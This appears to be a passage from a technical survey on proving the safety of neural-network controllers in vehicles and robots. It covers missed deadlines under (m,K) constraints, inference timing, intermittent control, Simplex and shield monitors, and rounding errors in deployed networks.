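Robots and vehicles increasingly use much larger networks. Manganaris and colleagues describe a shift to general-purpose models for household robots, vehicles and medical assistants. They argue that the models' growing complexity made these uses practical but also limits how confident anyone can be in them.

The controllers in the competition have at most 12 inputs, whereas a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Splitting the range of every input is impossible at that size, so verifiers split only a few inputs or neurons. They have still proved properties of the image classifier VGGNet16, which has more than 13,000 times as many parameters as the quadrotor's controller. However, each proof covers only one evaluation of the network and small changes to one image. A proof for a camera-based control loop would have to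 cover every image the camera might capture while the machine runs, and it would need a model of how those images depend on the machine's state.

Random testing works on systems of any size because it only requires running them. If N independent random runs all succeed, the probability of failure in a further run is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 successful runs, that bound is about 0.1%, regardless of the controller's size. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry uses sampling widely for this reason.

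Testing is also a good way to find failures. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, and CROWN-Reach disproved the double pendulum's requirement with a single run in which every variable started at its highest allowed value.

Sampling does not guarantee safety for every state. Suppose the quadrotor crashed from every start in one small region, a tenth as wide as the starting set in each of six directions. This region would fill only a millionth of the set, and 3,000 random runs would have a 0.3% chance of hitting it. The statistical bound would still be correct, since random starts would almost never fail, but it applies only if real starts and disturbances follow the same distribution as the tests. A steady wind or a deliberate attack could push the quadrotor into that region repeatedly.

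## Can the proof for a neural controller also cover missed deadlines?

The three competition tools that update the command once per period assume that a new command arrives every time. The two methods for nonlinear plants with missed deadlines allow late commands, but Huang and colleagues tested them only on controllers given by short linear or cubic formulas. A machine whose neural controller sometimes misses deadlines needs a proof that covers both the network and the misses. The existing methods can be combined to provide one, at least for small systems, but hardly anyone has done so.

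### Why a network's answer comes late

*Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025) cites earlier research that traced variation in the running time of driving networks to six sources: input data, data transfer, the model, the software that runs it, the hardware and the rest of the perception system.

How much the input affects running time depends on the network. A car can save time by passing only the important parts of each image to the network, but *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) found that running times then vary more, because the size of those parts changes from frame to frame. *FALCON* (2026), which runs driving networks on a programmable chip, found almost no correlation between the running time of a network called SparseOcc and the number of objects in the scene.

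Other programs on the same computer can slow a network even when its input never changes. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) timed one network on a fixed input. With TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks on graphics processors, the mean time was 1.23 milliseconds and the slowest of 500 runs took 3.92 milliseconds. When another program put a light load on the memory, the mean rose only to 1.47 milliseconds, but the slowest of 2,000 runs took 6.79 milliseconds. Part of the increase in the slowest time may come from the larger number of runs, which makes a very slow one more likely.

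A graphics processor usually waits for the main processor to start each computation, so a busy main processor can delay it. In tests of 50,000 runs each, *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) compared this arrangement with one in which the graphics processor runs the whole loop by itself. The slowest runs took similar times in both arrangements when other programs were not keeping the main processor busy. When they were, only the usual arrangement repeatedly produced very late results.

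On *FALCON*'s chip, the control program constantly checks whether the accelerator has finished. Giving it real-time priority, the obvious remedy, made the slowest frames worse, with a tail ratio of 3.56 or 4.09 depending on how much of the program received that priority. Reserving processor cores for the program reduced the ratio to 1.077.

Lateness of this size can matter. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added a constant delay to networks that drive a simulated car. The car completed at least 91% of its routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, but with 200 milliseconds it completed at most 8% and collided on at least 83%. Some newer driving models are far slower. *FactorDrive* (2026), which reasons in several steps before planning a path, took 3.46 seconds on average on a data-centre graphics processor.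 The two results are not directly comparable, because *FactorDrive* plans a path that a car can follow for a while before it needs a new one.

None of these measurements gives an (m,K) constraint. If a network misses each deadline independently with probability 1%, it violates (1,3) about once in 5,000 runs, or once every 50 seconds with a period of 10 milliseconds. Violations are more frequent if a competing program slows several runs in a row.

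### Bounding the response time

DART, a framework from 2019, gives networks a guaranteed response time. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, DART measures how long each layer of a network takes on different processors, divides the network into stages of consecutive layers, and runs the stages as a pipeline across ordinary and graphics processors. It admits a new task only if a timing analysis shows that the tasks can meet their timing constraints. The analysis includes the time spent copying data, passing results between processors and interrupting the graphics processor.

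Splitting a network into stages lets a more urgent network run before the first one finishes. If a mapping network has just started a 60-millisecond computation, a steering network that needs the same processor may have to wait for all of it. If the mapping network runs in six 10-millisecond stages, and urgent work goes first between stages, the wait is at most 10 milliseconds.

DART shortened the worst-case response time of real-time tasks by up to 98.5% compared with existing frameworks, and raised the throughput of less urgent tasks by up to 17.9%. Its guarantee depends on measured layer times. Zhu and colleagues leave interference through shared memory to future work, although the measurements above show that it can slow a network considerably.

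A bound on the response time can provide an (m,K) constraint even if the bound exceeds the period. Suppose the period is 10 milliseconds, every run finishes within 25 milliseconds, and the system uses the skip strategy for late runs. Each run then delivers its command by the end of its third period, so at most two misses occur in a row and the constraint is (2,3). The proof for the plant must also account for measurements that are up to 30 milliseconds old when the command takes effect.

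Schedulers for neural networks do not necessarily offer this middle option. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) separates periodic tasks that must meet every deadline from requests whose lateness only lowers the quality of service.

### Following hits and misses together

A proof can cover both the neural controller and missed deadlines if the reachability analysis allows for either a met or a missed deadline in each period. The analyst encloses the states that can follow a met deadline and, whenever the weakly-hard constraint permits a miss, those that can follow a missed one. The system is safe if none of these enclosures contains an unsafe state.

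The analyst can merge all sets that belong to the same state of the constraint's automaton instead of following every pattern separately. For (1,3), this leaves three sets per period. The proof stays valid but can become less precise, because merging may add system states that no run reaches.

In the two-ReLU loop, for example, the next state is 1.1x + u + w, where x is the current state, the network's command u is always −0.8x, and the disturbance w is at most 0.05. The safe limit is 1. If the state starts within a distance a of its target, a miss with a zero command leaves it within 1.1a + 0.05 one period later. After a hit, linear relaxation with a lower slope of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.7a + 0.05.

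From a starting distance of 0.8, a miss followed by a hit gives bounds of 0.93 and 0.70. A hit followed by a miss gives 0.61 and 0.72, and two hits give 0.61 and 0.48. In every pattern the distance stays below 1 and ends within 0.8, so the loop is safe under (1,2) for all time.

The same relaxation fails for (2,3). If the plant starts within a of its target, two misses at the start are safe only when a is at most 0.739. After a hit and two misses, the bound on the distance is 0.847a + 0.1655, which is no larger than a only if a is at least 1.08, so no value of a meets both conditions. Splitting the network's input at zero removes the relaxation error, and the bound after a hit becomes 0.3a + 0.05. The bound after a hit and two misses is then 0.363a + 0.1655, and the proof succeeds for every start within 0.739 of the target.

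The relaxation can also prove (2,3) without splitting if its lower slope is 1, which gives 0.5a + 0.05 after a hit. A verifier that adjusts its slopes could find this one, so the failure comes from the particular relaxation used, not from relaxation in general.

The table shows how many consecutive misses can be proved safe using each bound, when at least one hit must follow. The third column gives the results of checking each block of K periods separately, and the fourth gives the results of using the automaton to exclude patterns that violate the constraint across two blocks.

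| Bound on the network | Distance after a hit | Misses proved, by block | Misses proved, with automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation, lower slope 0.5 | 0.7a + 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Relaxation, lower slope 1 | 0.5a + 0.05 | 2 | 3 |
| Exact, by splitting at zero | 0.3a + 0.05 | 3 | 5 |

Five misses is the true limit. If the controller misses six deadlines in every seven and the disturbance stays at 0.05, the plant eventually passes 1 even if it starts at its target. But if the controller misses the first five deadlines, the plant has to start within 0.43 of its target to avoid passing 1.

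A loose bound on the network forces the scheduler to meet more deadlines than necessary. With the loosest relaxation in the table, it must guarantee that one in every two runs meets its deadline, although one in six would be enough. A slower but more precise verifier, which runs only once at design time, could save processor time for as long as the machine operates.

### Keeping track of the held command

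Under the hold strategy, the proof must also track the last command. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) already defines its reachable set over pairs of a plant state and a command. Its controller is never late, but the same pairs would also work for the hold strategy.

The analyst also has to preserve the relationship within each pair. Suppose the two-ReLU loop starts within 0.8, the first run is a hit and the second a miss. After the hit, the state lies within 0.29 of the target and the command, which the actuators now repeat, lies between −0.64 and 0.64. If the analyst combines these ranges freely, the next state can be as far away as

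1.1 × 0.29 + 0.64 + 0.05 = 1.009,

which is just outside the safe set. But the state and the command both came from the same starting state x₀. Substituting it gives −0.47x₀ plus the disturbances, and the true maximum is only 0.48. Tools that express the present state as a function of the starting state can make this substitution, provided they keep the held command in the same form.

### Two existing methods that could accept a network

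The radius method that Huang and colleagues published in 2019 already applies, in principle, to neural controllers. The controller's Lipschitz constant multiplies the error after a miss, so overestimating the constant inflates the bound on that error.

In the first example, the controller's constant is 1.618, and the method proves (1,3) from any start within 1.947 of the target. Suppose a network produced the same commands, but the calculated bound on its constant were twice as large, at 3.236. The safe starting distance would fall to about 0.085, and the controller would need nine hits after a miss instead of two, so the method could prove only (1,10). If the bound exceeded 3.33, the method could prove nothing for arbitrary patterns. The designer would also have to prove the network's rate of decay, which is harder than for a linear controller.

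SAW, the grid tool from Huang and colleagues, needs only two one-period enclosures for each cell, one for a hit and one for a miss. A tool for neural controllers could supply the first, and the second doesn't involve the network because the command is zero on a miss. The rest of the procedure would stay the same.

Small cells also make the network easier to bound. In the two-ReLU loop, twenty cells of width 0.1 cover the safe set. Each lies on one side of zero, so one neuron is on and the other off, and even the simple relaxation is exact. Following SAW's procedure by hand with these cells proves (2,3) for every start within 0.6. The true limit is 0.739, and the difference comes from rounding the sets up to whole cells.

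For a plant with two state variables, the computation looks manageable. In the 2026 competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach needed between 0.03 and 0.2 seconds per control period for the single pendulum. At that rate, a grid of 2,500 cells would take between one and nine minutes. For the quadrotor's 12 state variables, the same number of divisions per axis would give more than 10²⁰ cells, so the grid would limit such a proof long before the network did.

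### What researchers have proved so far

A published proof that a neural controller stays safe under an (m,K) constraint is hard to find and may not exist yet. Xu and colleagues study both missed deadlines and errors in neural networks, but they treat the two separately and call analyzing the combined effect an open challenge. Most of their methods also apply only to linear plants.

The closest work deals with delays. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* proves that certain loops are exponentially stable however long the delay is, as long as it remains constant. The method encloses the network between two straight lines through the target, then uses the fact that the plant's state variables never become negative. Consider the plant

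dx/dt = −2·x(t) + x(t−τ) + u(t−τ),

where τ is the delay and the network's command always lies between −0.5 and 0.5 times the measured state. The total delayed influence then lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times the old state. It is never negative, so the state stays positive, and even at its largest it is weaker than the immediate pull of −2 towards the target. The plant therefore settles for every τ.

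Checking these conditions takes little computation, and in the published tests it was orders of magnitude faster than an established method based on matrix inequalities. But the conditions exclude many useful controllers. In the two-ReLU loop, the plant drifts away unless the network corrects it, so no proof can succeed if that correction may arrive arbitrarily late. The certificate also doesn't directly cover missed deadlines, because under hold the age of the command grows with each miss and drops after a hit.

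*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) bounds the output of a network that gives pilots collision-avoidance advice, then computes which states the aircraft can reach when the pilots take time to respond. The method proved the modelled system safe despite this delay, but in the model, the network delivers its advice on time.

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, prove that a control loop with a neural controller has a Lipschitz constant, and use this to search for the loop's worst behaviour from a given starting set. They tested the method on adaptive cruise control. The Lipschitz constant would remain finite under a fixed pattern of misses, whether each miss holds the previous command or replaces it with zero, so the method could in principle treat each permitted pattern as a separate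 system. For (1,3) over ten periods, that would require 60 searches, and the number grows with the horizon.

### A quick answer now and a better one later

After a miss, a machine can also use a command from a smaller, faster network. Xu and colleagues study this arrangement with one network on the vehicle and a larger one in a data centre, which they call the edge and the cloud. The vehicle applies whichever command arrives first. When the cloud's command arrives, the controller mixes the two:

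u = α·u_edge + (1 − α)·u_cloud,

where α is between 0 and 1. The cloud's command may be several periods old, so the model keeps a record of past states and computes the controller's gains for that delay.

The test uses a model of a small racing car that has to brake to a stop. The edge network takes 0.02 seconds and has an error of 42.53%. The cloud network has an error of 21.08% but takes 0.1 seconds, plus 0.1 seconds for the connection. Over 500 simulated runs per strategy, the average deviation from the ideal speed was 27.38 for the two networks combined, 41.04 for the cloud alone and 113.57 for the edge alone.

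The ranking depends on the delay, so the most accurate network is not always the safest choice. In a second test with other settings, the cloud alone had a slightly lower deviation than the combination when its delay was 0.02 seconds, at 21.36 compared with 24.23. When the delay doubled, the cloud's deviation rose to 42.66, while the combination's barely changed, at 24.85.

These figures are averages from simulation and give no guarantee for the worst run. The measure also divides each error by the ideal speed, which approaches zero as the car stops, so very small errors near the end can dominate the result. Xu and colleagues chose α by trial to minimise this same measure.

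A version of the idea with bounded error could strengthen a proof considerably. Suppose an edge network replaces the zero command after each miss in the two-ReLU loop, and its estimate of the state is never wrong by more than 42.53%. After a miss, the plant's distance from its target is at most 0.64a + 0.05, compared with 1.1a + 0.05 under the zero command. The bound shrinks for every a above 0.14, so the loop would be safe from any start within 1 even if the larger network never produced a command. The proof would require a guaranteed limit on the edge network's error, and the edge network would also have to be on time.

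### Dividing computing time by its effect on safety

When several networks share one graphics processor, a designer can also decide which of them should be large and accurate. Xu and colleagues consider a linear plant in which a separate network estimates each state variable. Each available network has a cost and an error bound, and the task is to choose one per variable, within a budget, so that the reachable set stays as narrow as possible. If E contains all possible estimation errors, the set evolves as

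x[k+1] ∈ (A + BK)·x[k] ⊕ BK·E,

where A and B describe the plant, K is the controller's gain matrix here, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. In the two-ReLU loop, an estimation error e changes the next state by −0.8e. With several variables, the same error can matter much more in one than in another.

Trying every combination soon takes too long because each needs its own reachability analysis, and five state variables with eight possible networks each give 32,768 combinations. Xu and colleagues test three shortcuts. The first upgrades one network at a time and discards any choice that uses more of the budget than another and gives a wider reachable set. It found nearly all the best trade-offs. The second upgrades the variables in a fixed order, which takes far fewer analyses but misses some of these trade-offs. The third, and fastest, calculates the plant's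 sensitivity to an error in each variable, then chooses the networks that minimise the sum of each sensitivity times its error bound. It needs only one reachability analysis for a given budget.

In a test of the sensitivity method, a simulated racing car used three networks to estimate the track's width, the car's distance from the centre and the car's orientation. The sensitivities were 5.62 for width, 5.62 for distance and 5.28 for orientation. From 21 starting positions, the car stayed closest to its ideal path when large networks estimated width and distance. Using a large network only for width even worked better than using large networks only for distance and orientation, although it needed fewer resources. The result supports the ranking, but a 6% difference between sensitivities hardly explains it. The networks' actual errors on the track may have mattered more.

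The reachable sets in the other two case studies are not safety proofs, because the error bounds came from average accuracy. One study derived its bounds from image-classification scores, and the other from the average error in estimated distances. A single image can produce a much larger error, and the plant can then leave the computed set. The distance-estimating networks had such large errors that some computed trajectories diverged, and Xu and colleagues no longer considered it meaningful to label the choices safe or unsafe.

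## How can a system skip or switch controllers and stay safe?

A system can skip runs of its controller on purpose to save energy or computing time, or hand control to another controller for a while. It can base the decision on its current state, whereas an (m,K) constraint has to be safe whatever state the plant is in.

### Skipping a run when the state allows it

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, start with a linear plant and a trusted controller that keeps it safe if it runs in every period. They compute an invariant set for this controller and, inside it, a smaller set from which the plant is sure to stay in the invariant set after one period with a zero command.

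The plant from the two-ReLU loop illustrates both sets. Its next state is 1.1x + u + w, the disturbance w is at most 0.05 in either direction, and states more than 1 from the target are unsafe. The trusted controller sends −0.8x, but the actuator can deliver at most 0.14 in either direction. Near the edge of the safe set, a distance a from the target therefore becomes at most 1.1a − 0.14 + 0.05, which is no more than a if a is at most 0.9. This makes the interval [−0.9, 0.9] invariant. At 0.95 the plant is still safe, but a steady disturbance would carry it past 1 despite full correction. After a zero command, the distance is at most 1.1a + 0.05, which stays within 0.9 if a is at most about 0.773.

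In each period, a monitor compares the measured state with the smaller set. If the state is beyond 0.773, the trusted controller has to run; otherwise, the machine may skip it. For example, if the plant starts at 0.5 and the disturbance pushes outwards at full strength, three skips move it to 0.6, 0.71 and then 0.831. The trusted controller then needs seven periods to bring it back within 0.773, but the plant never leaves the invariant set. The plant stays in that set under any skipping rule, so the rule can be a neural network that nobody has verified.

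Under the worst disturbance, the machine can safely skip ten runs in a row if it starts at the target, but only one if it starts at 0.77. An (m,K) constraint that covered every start within 0.9 would allow no misses, because a miss at 0.9 can lead to 1.04.

Huang and colleagues describe the smaller set as the states from which the plant can accept any command, but their formula covers only the zero command. If the actuator can receive any command up to 0.14, the limit in the example falls from 0.773 to 0.645. This difference matters when an untrusted network supplies the command.

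When the disturbances are known in advance and the controller has a simple formula, an optimisation program can choose the skips. Otherwise, the method uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties. The network takes the current state and the latest disturbance as inputs, and it is penalised for large commands and when the system leaves the smaller set.

The test used a simulated car that had to stay 120 to 180 distance units behind another. Each time the trusted controller ran, it solved an optimisation problem over the next ten periods. In 500 cases of 100 periods each, fuel consumption fell by an average of 16.28% when the controller was skipped whenever the monitor allowed, and by 23.83% with the learned rule, so about two thirds of the saving needed no learning. The learned rule skipped 79.4 of every 100 runs. The monitor and the skipping network took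 0.02 seconds per period and the trusted controller took 0.12 seconds per run, so total computing time fell by about 60%.

These savings depend on how the car in front behaves. In the main test, its speed swung between about 31 and 49 every four seconds. If these are metres per second, its acceleration reached about 14 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car can manage. In other tests, savings were generally larger when the front car's speed varied less or more regularly. The exception was completely random speeds, which still gave significant savings. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the trusted controller's poor performance in that case.

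### Switching between neural controllers

A system can also switch between several controllers. In *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020) compute an invariant set for each controller and let the system use any controller whose set contains the current state. That controller keeps the state inside its set, so at least one safe choice remains in the next period. The system can therefore operate anywhere in the union of the sets, which may be larger than any one of them.

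The method approximates a neural controller with Bernstein polynomials, as ReachNN does, and treats the approximation error as an additional disturbance. For one of the controllers tested, with commands scaled between −1 and 1, a single cubic polynomial over the whole safe set had an error bound of 0.27, which was so large that the computed invariant set was empty. Raising the degree to 7 reduced the bound only to 0.163. Dividing the safe set into three parts, each with its own cubic polynomial, reduced it to 0.102. This also gave a larger invariant set and took 2 hours to compute instead of 41.

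A second network learns which controller to use, with penalties for large commands and unsafe choices. If it picks a controller whose set does not contain the current state, a guard replaces that choice with a random safe one. Wang and colleagues tested this on a nonlinear oscillator with two neural controllers and on cruise control with one conventional and one neural controller. The table gives averages over 500 starting states per system, with energy measured as the summed size of the commands.

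| System and measure | Learned switching | First controller only | Second controller only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, safe runs | 100% | 86.4% | 95.6% | 92% |
| Oscillator, energy | 127.8 | 130.1 | 164.1 | 383.8 |
| Cruise control, safe runs | 100% | 97.4% | 99% | 99.6% |
| Cruise control, energy | 835.7 | 854.8 | 997.5 | 1,085.5 |

Learned switching used only about 2% less energy than the more efficient single controller in both systems. Safety improved more, especially for the oscillator. The comparison somewhat favours switching because the starting states came from the union of the controllers' invariant sets, so some states lay outside the invariant set of the single controller being tested.

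The guard was rarely needed, since more than 99.6% of the oscillator runs and all the cruise-control runs were safe without it. Learned switching also remained safe in every test when the disturbances were twice as large as assumed, although the proof no longer applied. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to extend to many state variables, because the polynomial approximation and the invariant sets then require a lot of computation.

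### Simplex and shields

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, combines a high-performance controller that needs no analysis or safety guarantee with a simple safe controller and a monitor that decides which of them acts. Neural Simplex, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, uses a neural network as the high-performance controller. The designer has to compute only the region from which the safe controller can recover, so the network can be any size and can change later without a new proof.

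The monitor has to act before the plant leaves this region. In the example with the limited actuator, the safe controller can recover from any distance up to 0.9. If the monitor checked only the current state, it would leave the network in control at 0.89, where a wrong command of 0.14 could take the plant to 1.17. A better monitor computes the worst next state under the network's proposed command. At 0.7, it would accept a zero command, which leads to at most 0.82, and reject a command of 0.14, which could lead to 0.96.

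A shield removes unsafe actions from the controller's options, or corrects them, and needs no separate safe controller. The designer divides the states into a finite grid and treats control as a game against an environment that always makes the worst move. A search works backwards from the unsafe states and removes every action that could lead to a state with no safe continuation. The resulting shield blocks an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

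*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends shields to limits on speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration. Suppose a car moves three grid cells per step and can slow down by at most one cell per step. It will travel two more cells, then one, before it stops, so the shield must keep it from reaching that speed with fewer than three free cells ahead. To enforce an acceleration limit, the shield must store the car's last two positions. Each further derivative adds one stored position and, in the worst case, multiplies the computing time by the number of grid cells.

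The faster method handles the limits one at a time and discards unsafe combinations before adding the next. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, it computed a shield with four limits in 24.3 seconds, while a method that handled all the limits at once exceeded the 60-second cutoff. With a wider range of commands and slightly looser limits, neither method finished in time, because the early limits no longer ruled anything out. These are small problems, with only two position variables.

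The table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | Computed in advance | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent control | Invariant set of one trusted controller, and the states from which a zero command is harmless | The trusted controller runs, so that period saves nothing |
| Switching among controllers | Invariant set of every controller | A random safe controller replaces the learned choice |
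| Simplex | Region from which the safe controller can recover | The safe controller takes over, usually with lower performance |
| Shield | Permitted actions for every grid cell or short history of cells | The controller has to use a permitted action |

Frequent interventions can remove much of the benefit of a better controller. In simulations by Cano and colleagues, vehicles with shields for more derivatives avoided high speeds and sharp turns but tended to take longer to finish. Zhu and colleagues warn that frequent switching in Simplex can cause undesirable behaviour and reduce performance. They describe how Zhou and colleagues reduce the need for intervention by repairing the network, using the safe controller's commands as examples for states in which it would have had to intervene.

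### Monitoring several weakly-hard constraints

A monitor can also watch the pattern of misses instead of the plant's state, which helps when nobody can guarantee the pattern in advance, as with lost messages between vehicles. Hsieh (2022), in *Verification and Schedulability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Weakly-Hard Constraints*, determines the largest safe number of misses for every window length up to K. Relations between the constraints reduce the number of safety checks from K(K+1)/2 to at most 2K. For K = 100, that is at most 200 checks instead of 5,050. During operation, the monitor counts the misses in each window and switches to a safe mode, such as slowing the vehicle down, when the counts no longer guarantee safety.

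A monitor can accept more patterns of missed deadlines if it checks several constraints, each of which is enough for safety. Suppose a loop is safe whenever it satisfies either (1,3) or (2,7). Two misses followed by five hits violate (1,3) but satisfy (2,7), while a miss in every third run satisfies only (1,3). Both patterns are safe, but a monitor that checked only one constraint would react unnecessarily to one of them.

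Hsieh's published algorithm does not use this freedom, because it switches to the safe mode as soon as any window exceeds its limit. For a window of one run, the limit is zero unless the machine is safe without any on-time runs, so the monitor would switch at the first miss. A better version would switch only when the whole history no longer satisfies any constraint. Even that version would switch after the miss that broke the last constraint, so the safe mode would have to recover from one more miss than the proof allows.

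### When the monitor or the fallback is late

All these methods move the hard deadline from the main controller to the monitor and whatever replaces that controller. In the limited-actuator example, a plant at 0.9 can reach 1.04 if the trusted controller misses a single deadline. In the cruise-control experiment by Huang and colleagues, the trusted controller took 0.12 seconds on average, longer than the 0.1-second control period, so a typical run would have been late on the computer they used. Their safety theorem assumes that each command takes effect without delay. It applies to the simulation, but a real car would need a faster computer or a proof that includes the delay.

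A larger margin can allow for some lateness. If the machine in the example skips only when the distance is at most 0.657, the trusted controller can miss the run right after a skip and the plant will still be within 0.9. The controller must then run on time until the plant has returned.

The computing time saved by skipping is also hard to reuse. The trusted controller may have to run in any period, so the scheduler must reserve enough time for it. Other tasks can use that time only if they can wait or tolerate interruption.

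In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) address the timing problem by isolating the neural network from the safe controller on the same chip. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, creates a rich domain and a safe domain. The network runs under Linux in the rich domain. The safe domain runs a real-time operating system and contains the monitor, the safe controller, the sensors and the actuators. The hypervisor reserves memory bandwidth and partitions the caches to limit interference. It can also shut down a domain that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted copy.

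The first test used a Furuta pendulum with a control period of 4 milliseconds. The safe domain measures the angles and sends the state to the network, which returns a command. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks whether the state is still recoverable and whether a fresh command has arrived. If the command is late, the safe controller takes over and supplies a new one, so the system doesn't hold the previous command or set it to zero.

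In 10,000 samples, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, only 0.024 milliseconds less than the control period. The slowest times for the measured parts of the safe domain's work add up to less than 0.013 milliseconds. These measurements show how much easier the remaining hard deadline is to meet, but they are not proven bounds and, at one sample per control period, cover only 40 seconds of operation.

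The monitor computes an instability index that is 0 at the upright position and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. Because the index is quadratic, 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the distance from the upright position to the edge. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching, but it also keeps the safe controller in control for longer.

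Nesti and colleagues state that the monitor would have to predict the next state to guarantee stability. They omitted this prediction because time and resources were limited and the estimated region was conservative, and they report that the omission never caused a failure in extensive experiments. They also simulated points on the region's edge with model parameters varied by 5%, and the safe controller recovered from every point tested. They acknowledge that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

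Isolation does not help if the monitor has wrong information about the system's state. A known bound on the measurement error is easy to include. If the error is at most 0.05, the machine in the example may skip only when the measured distance is at most 0.723, instead of 0.773. However, Huang et al. and Wang et al. both assume exact measurements. Cano et al. assume that their shield observes every position, but they cite earlier shields that allow for delayed or partial observations.

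The pendulum's monitor reads the angles from encoders, so it does not depend on a neural network. Many vehicles use networks to recognise obstacles in camera images, and a monitor that relies on the same networks is exposed to their errors. Skipping frames can make this worse. In *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues describe a method that skips more than 80% of video frames while still finding the important ones effectively. A monitor that depended on the remaining frames would have to allow for everything that could happen between them. For their second test machine, a rover, Nesti and colleagues use a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles. The rover carries a laser scanner as well as a camera, and a monitor that measures distances with the scanner does not need a network to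 recognise the obstacles.

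## What do the proofs assume about the real machine?

A safety proof covers a mathematical model in which the controller calculates exactly, the plant follows a known equation, disturbances and measurement errors have known limits, and the unsafe set contains every state that could cause harm. If the real machine violates one of these assumptions, the proof is still correct for the model but may not apply to the machine.

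### Rounding on the chip

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a chip stores each number in limited bits and rounds the result of almost every operation. With floating-point numbers, the result also depends on the order of the operations, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that correct bounds on the real-number network's output can fail to contain the deployed network's output.

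The rounding error depends heavily on the number format. For a cruise controller with three state variables, *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) gives worst-case errors of 0.146 with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 0.0000174 with 32-bit ones. Small embedded controllers often use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits after the binary point and need less chip area.

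A small error can break a proof that leaves no margin. In the example with the limited actuator, the interval [−0.9, 0.9] is invariant only because the full command of 0.14 exactly cancels the worst drift at its edge. A chip with eight bits after the binary point truncates 0.14 to about 0.137. A steady disturbance then pushes a plant that starts at 0.9 past the safe limit of 1 after 15 periods. The proof holds again if the plant starts within 0.867 of its target.

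Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, treat the problem as a game. They start with a control envelope, a rule already proved safe for all time that permits certain commands in each state. One player chooses a permitted command, and the other disturbs the measurement and the command within stated limits. The envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the plant safe. They then check whether the network's command does so in every state. A program called Daisy chooses the number of bits for each variable so that the rounding error stays within the limits used in the proof.

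Their introductory example is a robot that can only stand still or move forwards, at distance p from a wall. The envelope permits any speed v for which p − T·v ≥ 0, where T is the longest time between commands. At the wall the only permitted speed is zero, so the slightest positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because repeated small errors can still push the robot into the wall. If the robot can also reverse, it can correct these errors, and the envelope becomes robust.

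The check also exposed a weakness in a published cruise-control envelope, which relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved the new version robust. The table shows their results for four networks, two of which advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft.

| Network | Proof without errors (minutes) | Proof with errors (minutes) | Bits needed if all variables have the same length | Clock cycles per run |
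|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous command | 2.0 | 9.3 | 32 | 567 |
| Cruise control, three possible commands | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32 | 579 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 18.9 | 27.5 | 42 | 655 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 15.8 | 19.1 | 42 | 656 |

The first network may err by up to 1.0 in the acceleration it commands. Surprisingly, it still needed 32 bits, probably because the analysis assumes the worst rounding in every operation. Daisy could use the whole allowance for rounding, which leaves no guaranteed margin for inaccurate brakes. The second network chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating, so a tiny error can change its choice. The proof therefore has to show that wherever rounding could change the choice, each possible choice is safe.

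The cycle counts are exact for the programmable chip that Teuber and colleagues targeted. At 100 megahertz, each network would finish in under 7 microseconds, so networks this small need not cause missed deadlines.

The robot's envelope could cover some misses because it requires a new command at least every T seconds rather than every period. If T is three periods, a command that is safe for T seconds stays safe through two consecutive misses under the hold strategy. A network proved to satisfy that envelope would be safe under (2,3) if each new command takes effect at the moment of measurement, as the model assumes.

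*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024) describes Nexus, a tool that accounts for rounding in reachability analysis over a limited time. Nexus runs POLAR-Express with an allowance for rounding added to the command in every period. If the flowpipes are safe, a second program, Aster, looks for a fixed-point version of the network that stays within the allowance. Of 12 benchmarks, Nexus proved seven safe with an allowance of 0.001 and produced code for five of them. With an allowance of 0.00001, it proved eight safe and produced code for seven.

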